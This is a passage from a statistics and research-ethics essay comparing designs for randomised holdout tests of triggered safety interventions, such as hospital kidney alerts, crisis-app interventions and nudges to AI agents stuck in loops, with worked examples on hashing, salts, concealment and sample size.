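But a team that launches an alert without a holdout also experiments on people without their consent, and learns much less from it. If the harm at the two non-teaching hospitals was real, using the alert for the 386 control patients as well would have caused about 27 more deaths. Without a control arm, the hospitals would probably have attributed the deaths to the patients' illnesses. Wilson finds it strange that a hospital may be able to use an alert without any real oversight but not to study it rigorously.

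In the electrocardiogram trial, the alert could have prevented about 56 deaths in the control arm, if its benefit was real and half of the patients were controls. But nobody knew beforehand whether the alert would help, just as Wilson and colleagues did not know that theirs might do harm. A holdout is defensible while informed people are unsure which arm is better off, which medical ethicists call equipoise. The case for withholding a response weakens as evidence of its benefit grows.

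Whether an alert may be withheld also depends on what else protects the person in the holdout. Wilson's control patients had doctors who could read the same test results. A person who writes to a chatbot at night may have nobody else who could notice the danger, so a hospital's withholding of an alert does little to justify withholding one when someone is using a chatbot.

### Withholding only the addition

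A team can often give everyone the usual help and randomise only an addition to it, so that nobody goes without a response. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied a question that suits this approach in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*. Their trial ran on Koko, a mental health app where Morris worked. Classifiers flagged posts that suggested a current mental health crisis. Users in the treatment arm then received a Barrier Reduction Intervention, a brief exchange meant to increase their use of crisis resources, as Epistemonikos' *Brief Online Help-seeking Barrier Reduction Intervention* describes.

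An app can test such an intervention while showing the same crisis resources to both arms. The comparison estimates what the intervention adds to the resources, which is what a team needs to know when deciding whether to add a feature to existing safeguards. The test can't show whether the resources themselves help, because everyone sees them.

MedPath reports that the trial assigned users to groups when they opened the app, before detection. Its triggered analysis included them only once a classifier had flagged a post.

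The outcome is harder to measure because an app can't detect whether somebody rang a helpline. The team has to ask users, and the intervention may affect who answers. Jaroszewski's analysis plan for the trial (2018), for example, compares how many users in each arm reported using crisis resources. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users in each arm ring a helpline, so the intervention has no effect. In the control arm, 40% of callers and 40% of the others answer the follow-up question, which gives 80 callers among 400 replies, or 20%. In the treatment arm, callers are more willing to reply, so 60% of them do, compared with 40% of the others. That gives 120 callers among 440 replies, or 27%, and the intervention appears to add 7 percentage points. The team should therefore compare reply rates as well as answers, and prefer an outcome it can observe for everyone.

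### A small holdout with a stopping rule

Where a team does need a silent arm, it can make the arm small. A small holdout estimates the same effect as an even split and exposes fewer people to silence, but the saving has a limit. Suppose that an even split needs 4,000 events, 2,000 of them held out. For the same precision, the other splits need these numbers:

| Holdout share | Events needed | Events held out |
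|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | about 11,100 | about 1,110 |
| 1% | about 101,000 | about 1,010 |

However small the holdout share, the team has to hold out at least 1,000 events, half as many as with an even split. A 10% holdout comes close to that minimum but takes almost three times as long as an even split. If the response turns out to be harmful, far more people will have received it by the end of the trial.

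A stopping rule reduces harm by ending the trial early if one arm is clearly doing worse. Its thresholds have to be strict, as they do for repeated checks of the split between arms. In the 2021 kidney trial, an outside board did an interim analysis when half of the patients had joined. The guidelines were to stop the trial if the p-value was at most 0.001 for benefit or 0.005 for harm, so weaker evidence was enough to stop for harm than for benefit.

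The stopping rule could not have caught the deaths at the non-teaching hospitals, because those hospitals joined only after the interim analysis. Even a separate interim analysis there, halfway through, would have had only about a one-in-four chance of stopping the trial, assuming the true death rates were those in the final results, 15.6% and 8.6%. The z-score for the difference is about 3.0 with all 765 patients. Halfway through, it would on average have been 3.0/√2, or 2.1, while a p-value of 0.005 requires 2.8.

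Coons reports that Wilson has since changed the design. New trials start at teaching hospitals and have a safety analysis at 50% recruitment before they expand to the other hospitals, where they have a second safety analysis. After each analysis, an outside board decides whether to continue. A chatbot company could similarly begin with less severe detections and have someone independent review the results before it includes more severe ones.

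A trial that stops early because the difference looks large is more likely to stop when chance has exaggerated that difference, so it will tend to overestimate it.

### Randomising only near the threshold

Many detectors produce a risk score, and the system acts when the score passes a threshold. A team would least like to withhold action from people with very high scores. Owen and Varian have analysed the tie-breaker design, in which the system always acts on high scores, never acts on low ones and randomises whether to act on those in between.

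The randomised events give a fair estimate of the response's effect on borderline cases, which is the information needed to decide whether to move the threshold. They do not show the effect on people with the highest scores, who may benefit more or may have problems too severe for a message to make a difference. If the electrocardiogram trial had always alerted physicians to patients far above its threshold, it could not have estimated the alert's effect on them without further assumptions.

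A team can use the other events too, if it assumes that the outcome changes with the score along a straight line in each arm. Suppose that the scores are spread evenly around the threshold and that the system randomises the middle share r of them. To estimate the effect at the threshold as precisely as a trial that randomises everybody, the team needs

relative sample size = 1 / (1 − ¾(1 − r²)²)

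The formula comes from the overlap between the score and the treatment. When the system randomises fewer events, treatment follows the score more closely and their effects are harder to tell apart.

| Share of events randomised | Relative sample size with the straight line | Relative sample size from randomised events alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 1 |
| Middle half | 1.7 | 2 |
| Middle fifth | 3.2 | 5 |
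| None | 4.0 | no estimate |

The last row is a regression discontinuity, in which the team compares people just above a fixed threshold with people just below it. Nobody's treatment depends on chance, which may be easier to defend to the people concerned, but the estimate relies entirely on the line assumed to relate score to risk. If the risk of harm rises steeply at high scores, a straight line fits badly and can show an effect where there is none. Randomising only the middle fifth is a reasonable compromise when there are many events, since the team can check the line against the randomised cases.

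### Switching sites on in random order

A staggered rollout eventually gives everybody the response and randomises only when each site, team or group of users gets it. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial when sites start in steps and keep the response. Many organisations can't launch everywhere at once anyway, so randomising the order may add no further delay. Everybody at a site switches together, so clinicians also don't get alerts for only some of their patients.

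Most of the months in which sites have the response come late in the rollout, when other improvements may already have lowered the failure rate. The team must therefore compare sites within the same period, just as it must estimate the effect separately for weeks with different holdout shares.

Wilson and colleagues cite two other studies of kidney alerts that show why this matters. A stepped-wedge trial of 24,059 episodes of kidney injury in the UK found shorter hospital stays but no change in mortality. A before-and-after study of 64,512 patients found that mortality fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. The second study could not rule out that care for kidney injury was improving for other reasons, although mortality among patients without kidney injury did not change over the same period.

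A staggered rollout can estimate the effect of the response only while some sites are still waiting for it, not a year later, when every site has it. It also has only as many units as there are sites or groups, so a company with users in one large pool would have to divide them into many groups that don't influence one another. Wang and Baiocchi's design, in which some people stop using the algorithm partway, could show whether doctors come to depend on an alert. But taking a safeguard away from people who have begun to rely on it may be harder to justify than making them wait for it.

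### Exemptions before assignment

Under any design, some people will be in too much danger to be randomised. The system has to identify them before it assigns them to an arm, because moving them afterwards can make the alert appear to have a large effect when it has none.

Suppose each arm has 1,000 events, of which 50 are severe and fail 80% of the time, while the other 950 fail 20% of the time. The response has no effect, so each arm has 40 + 190 = 230 failures, or 23.0%. Now suppose a safety reviewer finds the 50 severe events in the holdout and gives them the response, and the database records them as treated.

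| Arm as recorded | Events | Failures | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 1,050 | 270 | 25.7 |
| Holdout | 950 | 190 | 20.0 |

The response appears to raise the failure rate by 5.7 points. The reviewer acted decently towards 50 people, but the analysis now suggests switching off a harmless safeguard for everyone. Deleting the 50 events instead of moving them gives failure rates of 23.0% with the response and 20.0% without it, so the response still falsely appears to raise the rate by 3 points.

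Analysing every event in the arm that the system first assigned removes the false appearance of harm, because both arms return to a failure rate of 23.0%. But this can hide a real benefit. If the response halved failures among severe events and did nothing for the rest, the failure rate would be 21.0% with the response and 23.0% without it. If the reviewer also gives the response to the severe held-out events, both arms have a rate of 21.0% and the response appears to have no effect.

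If the system exempts severe events before assignment, each arm has 950 events with a failure rate of 20.0%, and everyone in severe danger gets the response. The trial then provides no evidence about severe events, so the team shouldn't extend its result to them. The exemption rule can only use information available before assignment, and the same code has to apply it to every event.

The kidney trials mostly excluded patients before assignment. In the 2021 trial, the detection algorithm excluded patients with end-stage kidney disease before it assigned anyone. Wilson and colleagues removed some patients after assignment, such as those who entered during a two-week upgrade of the record system, when alerts stopped. Such removals are safe only if the reason is unrelated to the patient's arm, and an upgrade affects both arms alike.

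Some people in the holdout will develop a severe condition only after assignment, so no rule can exempt them in advance. The system should help them as soon as it detects the change, using the same criteria in both arms, and the analysis should keep them in their original arm. The team can also count needing this emergency help as an outcome. If fewer people need it in the treatment arm, the response has done some good, and the team can learn this without leaving anyone in the holdout to get worse.

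## Hashed and random assignment compared

Tests of triggered interventions differ in what they assign, when they assign it and what happens in the control arm. The table compares eight of them with the hashed design for looping agents, for which there seems to be no published trial.

| Test | Unit of assignment | When the system picks the arm | Control condition | Main outcome | Effect it estimates |
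|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wink, 15 days | Developer or session (not stated) | Before any detection | Wink switched off | Failed calls, tokens, engineer interventions | Having Wink on, over all traffic |
| Wink, shadow test | Probably the trajectory | Not stated | Silent holdout | Share of checks that find misbehaviour | Correction, by the observer's own count |
| Tool-call review | Proposed call | At every call | Call runs without review | Task success | One review, with later reviews random |
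| Sense2Stop | Available minute | Every minute | No prompt | Stress and smoking over two hours | One prompt |
| Twitter prompts | User | At the first flagged reply | Silent holdout | Offensive tweets over six weeks | Having prompts on from the first flagged reply |
| Terminal-agent rules | Attempt at a task | Before the attempt | Sham, or no message | Task success | Specific advice, against a sham or silence |
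| Kidney alert, 2021 | Patient | When the patient first meets the criteria | Silent holdout | Worse injury, dialysis or death in 14 days | Having alerts on for the patient |
| Electrocardiogram alert | Patient | Before any alert | Routine care | Death in 90 days | Having the alert on, for all patients and for high-risk ones |
| Loop nudges by hash | Loop | At the first detection | Silent holdout | Recovery from the loop | Nudging a whole loop |

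In all of these designs, chance decides which cases get the intervention. All except Wink's 15-day test also record when a control case would have had it, so an analyst can compare treated cases with control cases that would have been treated. The designs differ most in the unit they assign. A test that assigns single calls or minutes estimates whether intervening at that moment helps, while one that assigns users or patients estimates the effect of having the feature on. Only the hashed design assigns whole events, such as loops, which fall between these units.

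### How long an arm lasts and how the system produces it

A team must choose how long each assignment to an arm lasts (one detection, one event or all of a user's events) and whether the system assigns the arm by a hash or by a random draw. These choices are easy to confuse, but any duration can be used with either method.

| How long the arm lasts | By hash | By random draw |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | Hash the event key and the number of the detection | Make a fresh draw at each detection |
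| One event | Hash the event key | Draw at the event's first detection and save the arm |
| All of a user's events | Hash the user's identifier | Draw at the user's first detection and save the arm |

In the example above, tossing a coin at every detection left 27% of loops with some detections nudged and others not. This is a reason to make assignments last longer, but not to prefer hashing, because a stored random draw keeps a loop's detections in the same arm just as well. Hashing can also produce short-lived assignments. If Sawarni and colleagues had hashed the run and call number instead of drawing each assignment at random, they could have analysed the data in the same way.

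The team still has to define an event key if it stores random draws. The system must match the detections at steps 14 and 15 to the same loop before it can look up the arm, so a key that changes between detections breaks both methods. But a hash guarantees the same arm only if the key is identical, whereas with stored draws the system can search for any unfinished loop in the session and reuse its arm. This helps when the detector can't identify exactly where a loop began.

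### What a hash saves

*Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) points out that a hashed arm does not need to be stored. If one server detects the loop at step 14 and another at step 15, both compute the same arm without communicating, even after a crash.

Speed is a weaker reason for hashing in this setting. The online retailer Wish answers hundreds of thousands of assignment requests per second, so the time each one takes matters. Detectors of stalled agents fire far less often, and many rely on a language model that takes seconds to answer. A database lookup of a few milliseconds makes no difference to them.

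The best argument for hashed assignment may be that anyone with the salt can audit it. Suppose a safety reviewer moves 50 severe events out of the holdout, and the database then lists them as treated. Recomputing the arms from the logged keys would reveal all 50. With a stored random draw, the altered rows would look like any others unless the database also kept a history of changes. Comparing the sizes of the arms would miss the change too, because with 1,000 events originally in each, a shift of 50 gives a χ² of 5, well below Microsoft's threshold for a mismatch.

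### What a stored draw needs, and what it allows

A stored draw needs a rule for simultaneous first detections. If two copies of the detector detect the same new loop at the same moment, each finds no saved arm and draws one. With a 10% holdout, the two draws disagree 18% of the time, and one copy may then nudge the agent while the database lists the loop as held out. A rule that always nudges when the draws disagree would leave only 1% of these loops in the holdout instead of 10%.

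The usual solution is for the database to accept only one row per event key. Both copies try to save their draw, only one succeeds, and both read the saved row back before they act:

```
on each detection:
    draw  = random number from 0 up to 1
    arm   = "holdout" if draw < h, otherwise "nudge"
    insert (key, draw, h, arm) unless the key already has a row
    saved = read the row for the key
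    act on saved.arm
```

Sawarni and colleagues had a similar problem in ToolSandbox, where an agent could propose several calls in one turn. They treated all the calls in a turn as a single decision.

The store also has to be available. If it fails, the system needs a default, and many teams would let it nudge. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 loops occur during outages, when agents also struggle and recover from only 40% of loops. The system nudges half of the other 9,500 loops, and agents recover from 80% in both arms because the nudge has no effect. The nudged loops, including the 500 from outages, then have 3,800 + 200 recoveries in 5,250, or 76.2%, against 80% in the holdout, so the nudge appears to do harm.

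Vorland, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization*, describe a trial with the same fault. Its researchers gave the intervention to all the early participants and randomised only the later ones, so the early ones had no chance of being controls. A team can avoid this by marking the loops it didn't randomise and leaving them out of the comparison, which is safe as long as outages are equally likely in both arms.

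But a store makes blocking possible. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, gives the example of a block of eight participants, with four in each arm. For a 10% holdout, the system could hold out exactly one loop in every block of ten. A hash can't do this because it assigns each loop without reference to the others.

Blocking gains very little when there are thousands of events. A hash with a 10% holdout would put about 1,000 of 10,000 loops in the holdout, with a standard deviation of 30. Even if it held out only 940, the standard error would rise by less than 3%. Blocking helps much more when there are few units. If the team assigns 20 repositories by hash, there is a 12% chance that none are held out, while blocking guarantees two. CONSORT describes simple randomisation as reliable for trials of several hundred participants or more, and suggests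 that trials with fewer than about 200 may benefit from some restriction on the randomisation.

The system can also run separate blocks for each type of stall or each version of the model, a method medical researchers call stratification. This keeps most of the difficult cases in a small trial from ending up in one arm.

A store also makes it easier to change assignment probabilities, although a hash allows it too. In an example from Bakshy and colleagues, PlanOut switches on a translation feature for 20% of users in the United States and 5% elsewhere. A user whose hash value is 0.12 has the feature in the United States and loses it on moving to France. If the assignment were stored, the user would keep the original arm. With either method, the team must log the probability in force at assignment, because the analysis depends on it. Vorland and colleagues mention a trial of sweeteners in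 which researchers raised one group's share from a fifth to a third partway through, because more people were dropping out of that group. The trial's researchers did not report allowing for the change in their analysis.

### A new assignment for each new event

*A re-randomisation design for clinical trials* (Kahan, Forbes and colleagues, 2015) proposes letting patients re-enter a trial and randomising them again at each new event. Its example is sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes repeated crises of severe pain. The SWIM trial compared ibuprofen with a placebo during these crises but let each patient take part only once. It needed 316 patients and stopped early because it couldn't recruit enough. At one of its centres, 46 patients had come in 121 times within a year, so randomising them again at each crisis could have given that centre up to 2.6 times as many observations.

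They show that this gives an unbiased estimate if the follow-up of one event ends before the system assigns the next one, assignments for the same patient are independent, and the effect is the same each time.

For looping agents, whether the condition on follow-up can be met depends on which outcome the team measures. If the outcome is whether the agent leaves the loop within ten steps, the system can wait until those steps are over before it assigns a new loop. If the outcome is whether the agent completes its task, all the loops in a session share one result and their follow-up periods overlap. The team then has to assign whole sessions or use the sequential methods described for tool-call reviews.

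Assignments must be independent, so the system cannot alternate the arms within each session to balance them. Suppose 1,000 sessions have a first loop, the system nudges half of them, and 80% recover in both arms. The nudge prevents later loops but otherwise does nothing. A second loop therefore occurs only in 200 difficult sessions that got silence the first time, and 40% of these loops recover. Alternation would assign all 200 to the nudge, so the recovery rate across all loops would be 69% with the nudge and 80% with silence, even though the nudge does not affect recovery.

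| Assignment of the second loop | Recovery with nudge | Recovery without nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite arm to the first loop | 480 of 700 (69%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Independent, even split | 440 of 600 (73%) | 440 of 600 (73%) |

Alternation puts every difficult second loop in the nudged arm, which makes the nudge appear harmful. Hashing a new key or making a new random draw for each loop divides the difficult loops evenly between the arms.

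If the effect differs between rounds, re-randomisation estimates an average, which can be misleading. Kahan and colleagues give the example of an educational intervention from which patients learn everything the first time, so later rounds add nothing and lower the average. A nudge that stays in the agent's context may behave the same way.

Kahan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Re-randomisation trials in multi-episode settings*, add that the team must decide whether to weight each event or each patient equally. Suppose half of all users have one loop, where a nudge adds 9 points, and the other half have two, where it adds 3 points per loop. The average per user is 6 points, but the average per loop is 5 because users with two loops count twice. The difference grows if a few users account for most of the loops. The paper covers only cases where the treatment doesn't affect whether later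 events occur, but a good nudge may well affect whether a user has another loop.

Making a fresh draw at every detection randomises within the event. This gives the team more assignments and lets it test effects that an event-level trial can't, such as whether a second nudge helps when the first has failed. However, few events get the same treatment throughout.

### In what sense a hash is random

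A hash is deterministic, so its output can stand in for random assignment only if it is unrelated to users' characteristics. *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform* (2017) argues that a user's arm is as good as random because it depends only on the user's identifier, through a hash with evenly spread values. These two properties aren't quite enough. The last digit of a hospital number has both, but if the hospital gives even numbers to emergency admissions, arms assigned by that digit will differ.

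With a hash, the randomness comes from the salt, a long string of random bits that a program generates before the experiment. Once the salt exists, every loop's arm is fixed. Because the salt is random, each loop has a 10% chance of landing in the holdout, and if the hash is good, its arm is practically independent of the others. A list of coin tosses written down before a trial is random in the same sense. The essential condition is that nobody chooses the salt based on outcomes or anything that predicts them.

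Hashed assignment also lets the team test the result. The team keeps all the keys and outcomes, generates 9,999 other salts, reassigns the events with each one and recomputes the difference between the arms. If the nudge did nothing, the outcomes would have been the same under any salt, so the real difference should look like one of the others. If 60 of the 9,999 differences are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 61/10,000, or about 0.006. Under each salt, events that share a key go to the same arm, so the test accounts for clustering without estimating the correlation. The team can run the same test with a stored draw if it can rerun its assignment procedure, including any blocks.

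Whether a hash is good enough has to be tested. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) describes Wish's original method, which used a fast hash function called FNV twice, with different suffixes, first to decide whether a user took part in an experiment and then to choose the arm. In an A/A test, the arms had the wrong sizes.

Across all users, the hash values that determined the arm were spread evenly from 0 to 99 (χ² = 107, where chance would give about 99). Among the 10% of users who took part, they were very uneven (χ² = 62,628). The hash that selected participants was related to the one that assigned arms, so the selection distorted those values. A check on all users would have missed this, so a team running an experiment on part of its traffic should test the hash on that part.

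Wish's new method computes one 64-bit hash and reduces it to a number from 0 to 9,999. The first two digits decide whether the user takes part, and the last two choose the arm. This made the arms even with all three hash functions that Li and colleagues tried. However, with FNV, users in the control arm of one experiment were still more likely to be in the control arm of another. The test statistic for this correlation was 13,366 with FNV, compared with 0.44 with MD5 and 0.31 with SpookyHash, both consistent with chance.

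Such a correlation makes one experiment's effect show up in another's results. Suppose a stronger model takes over in 60% of the loops that get a nudge and in 40% of those that don't, and that a takeover raises a loop's chance of recovery by 5 points. The nudge then appears to add 1 point even if it does nothing. Giving each experiment its own salt prevents this only if the hash function mixes the salt and the key thoroughly. HMAC-SHA256, which the design for loops uses, does this much better than FNV.

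### Why trialists distrust record numbers

CONSORT classes allocation by hospital number, date of birth or alternation as non-random and rejects the term "quasi-random" for it. Trials that use such methods generally give biased results, presumably because the people who enrol patients can work out which arm comes next. A doctor who knows that even numbers get the new drug can put off enrolling a frail patient until an odd number comes up. Preventing this is called allocation concealment.

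A hash with a known salt has the same weakness. PlanOut's salts contain the names of the experiment and the setting, which any engineer with access to the code can read. This does little harm when Facebook tests a button colour, because nobody decides by hand which users take part, but it matters more when a person decides whether an event is too severe for the experiment. A reviewer who can compute an event's arm may exempt severe events only when they would go to the holdout. In the earlier example, with 50 severe events in each arm, this would produce failure rates of 23.0% with the response and 20.0% without it, even though the response has no effect.

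Keeping the salt secret restores concealment. If the salt is a long random string that only the assignment service can read, nobody else can predict an arm better than chance. The team can still allow an audit by publishing a hash of the salt before the trial and the salt itself afterwards, so that anyone can confirm the salt never changed and recompute every arm.

Stored random draws also need protection. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, warns that people can subvert even a truly random sequence, for example by holding a thin envelope up to the light. Engineers who can query a table of pregenerated arms could likewise see assignments in advance. Vorland and colleagues suggest that generating assignments in real time may be better. If the system draws the arm at the first detection, nobody can look it up beforehand, whereas a leaked salt reveals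 every future arm assigned by a hash.

Blocking weakens concealment because someone who knows the block size can work out the last assignments in each block. CONSORT cites a study of 179 unblinded trials in which small blocks were associated with subversion. Larger blocks or blocks of varying size make the assignments harder to predict.

With either hashed or random assignment, once a user has received a prompt, anyone who reads the log knows the arm for that user's later events. Decisions about those events, such as whether to count a reply as offensive, should therefore come from code or from reviewers who can't see the arm.

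### Choosing a salt, and bad luck

A team that assigns users by hash can rig the comparison by choosing the salt. It could try 200 salts on last month's data and keep the one that gives the nudged arm the highest success rate relative to the other arm. On average, the best of 200 salts gives the nudged arm an advantage of about 2.7 standard errors, or about 4 points if the standard error is 1.5 points. If half of this difference persists during the experiment, a useless nudge will seem to add about 2 points.

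Microsoft's search for a balanced seed makes the estimate more precise without biasing it. But a team that tests its result by redrawing salts has to repeat the search for each redraw, because an unselected salt would give less similar arms. If the team picked the best of 200 salts, 1,000 redraws require 200,000 salts. Skipping the repeated search usually makes the test too cautious.

A team that assigns future loops has no past data to search, but it can still cheat by restarting the experiment with a new salt whenever early results disappoint. Five attempts at testing a useless nudge have a 12% chance of producing at least one statistically significant benefit, compared with 2.5% for a single attempt. Restarting with new random draws carries the same risk, so the team should register every start, including those it later abandons.

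Even an honestly chosen salt can produce unbalanced groups by chance. Microsoft changed the way its Edge browser stored some data, which users shouldn't have noticed, and a key measure of engagement fell with a p-value of 0.01. Microsoft recommends checking such results with a retrospective A/A analysis, which compares the same two groups before the experiment began. If they already differed, the fall probably has little to do with the change. New loops have no earlier data to compare, but the team can adjust for what it recorded before the first detection, such as the type of task and the number of steps so far. Random assignment is just as likely to produce unbalanced groups, though blocking by type of task would prevent some of the imbalance.

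### How large the holdout should be

Suppose a team has N independent events and holds out a share h of them. For an outcome that occurs with probability p, the standard error of the difference between the arms is approximately

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / (N·h·(1 − h)))

With 10,000 events and an outcome rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.5/√900, or 1.67 percentage points, for a 10% holdout and 0.5/√2,500, or 1.0 points, for an even split. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power). The detectable effect is therefore about 4.7 points for the 10% holdout and 2.8 points for the even split.

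The detectable effects are largest when the outcome rate is 50%. If 87% of loops recover in silence, as in the invented example at the start, they fall to about 3.1 and 1.9 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims in trials with people. At a 50% outcome rate, that threshold would raise the detectable effects to 6.1 and 3.6 points.

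How clustering changes these figures depends on the unit of assignment. The table again assumes 10,000 events from 2,000 users in 100 teams, with a correlation of 0.3 between events from the same user and 0.02 between events from different users in the same team. The row for events within users ignores the much weaker correlation within teams.

| What the team randomises | Variance relative to independent events | Detectable effect, 10% holdout (points) | Detectable effect, even split (points) |
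|---|---|---|---|
| Independent events | 1.0 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Events within users, simple comparison | 1.0 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Events within users, adjusting for the user | 0.81 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Users | 2.2 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Teams | 4.1 | 9.5 | 5.7 |

The design effect applies in full when the system assigns whole users or teams, but correlation between a user's events doesn't reduce power when it assigns each event separately. Whatever two events from the same user have in common counts twice if they land in the same arm and cancels out if they land in opposite arms. With independent assignments, the two cases balance on average, which is why Kahan and colleagues found that a simple comparison can have the same power as a trial with one event per person. This requires, among other things, that the chance of another event doesn't depend on the arm or on how well the user is doing.

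An analysis that adjusts for the user does better still, because it also uses the contrast between nudged and silent events of the same person. With m events per user and a correlation of ρ, the variance is about

(1 − ρ)(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (1 + (m − 2)ρ)

times that of independent events. For five events and a correlation of 0.3, this is 0.7 × 2.2/1.9, or 0.81. The adjustment must also allow for earlier assignments if their effects carry over.

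The row for teams is probably too optimistic for a 10% holdout. A hash would hold out only about ten teams, and could easily pick as few as five or as many as fifteen. With so few teams, the usual threshold of 1.96 is too low. Microsoft lists variance, power and balance as the main difficulties when it randomises whole groups of users. An even split with blocking would be much better here.

With more than two arms, the share assigned to each arm should depend on which comparison needs the most precision. On most of the websites in his trial of sales agents, Tannenbaum assigned 40% of visitors to each of two competing agents and 20% to no agent, because he expected the difference between the agents to be the smallest effect.

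### When to use which design

The team should first decide how long each assignment to an arm has to last. If the intervention teaches users something or stays in an agent's memory, everything that shares that learning or memory should stay in the same arm, whether that is a session, a user or a repository. Wang and Baiocchi show that randomising each decision gives a biased estimate of the effect of a full launch when people come to rely too much on an algorithm, grow tired of its alerts or gradually learn when to trust it.

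Assigning whole events is better when the outcome is known before the next event begins and little carries over. It gives far more units than assigning users, and correlation does not reduce its precision. Drawing a new assignment at each detection is the right choice when the team wants to know when to intervene and can either model the later assignments or measure an outcome that follows within minutes.

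When an assignment has to persist, hashing is preferable if several services need to know the arm, there is no reliable shared store, or outsiders should be able to check the assignment. Hashing requires a stable key, a strong hash function and a secret salt. A stored random draw is preferable if there are fewer than about 200 units, the probabilities will change during the trial, or the system can recognise a continuing event but can't write an exact key for it.

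A team can also combine the two by computing the arm with a hash at the first detection and then saving it. Two copies of the detector that fire together will save the same arm. A later change to the holdout share won't change the arm of an event under way, and if the store fails, the system can recompute the arm from the key and the share in force when the event began. This is probably the best default for a team with thousands of looping agents and no need for blocks. A team with 20 repositories to assign should use a blocked random draw.
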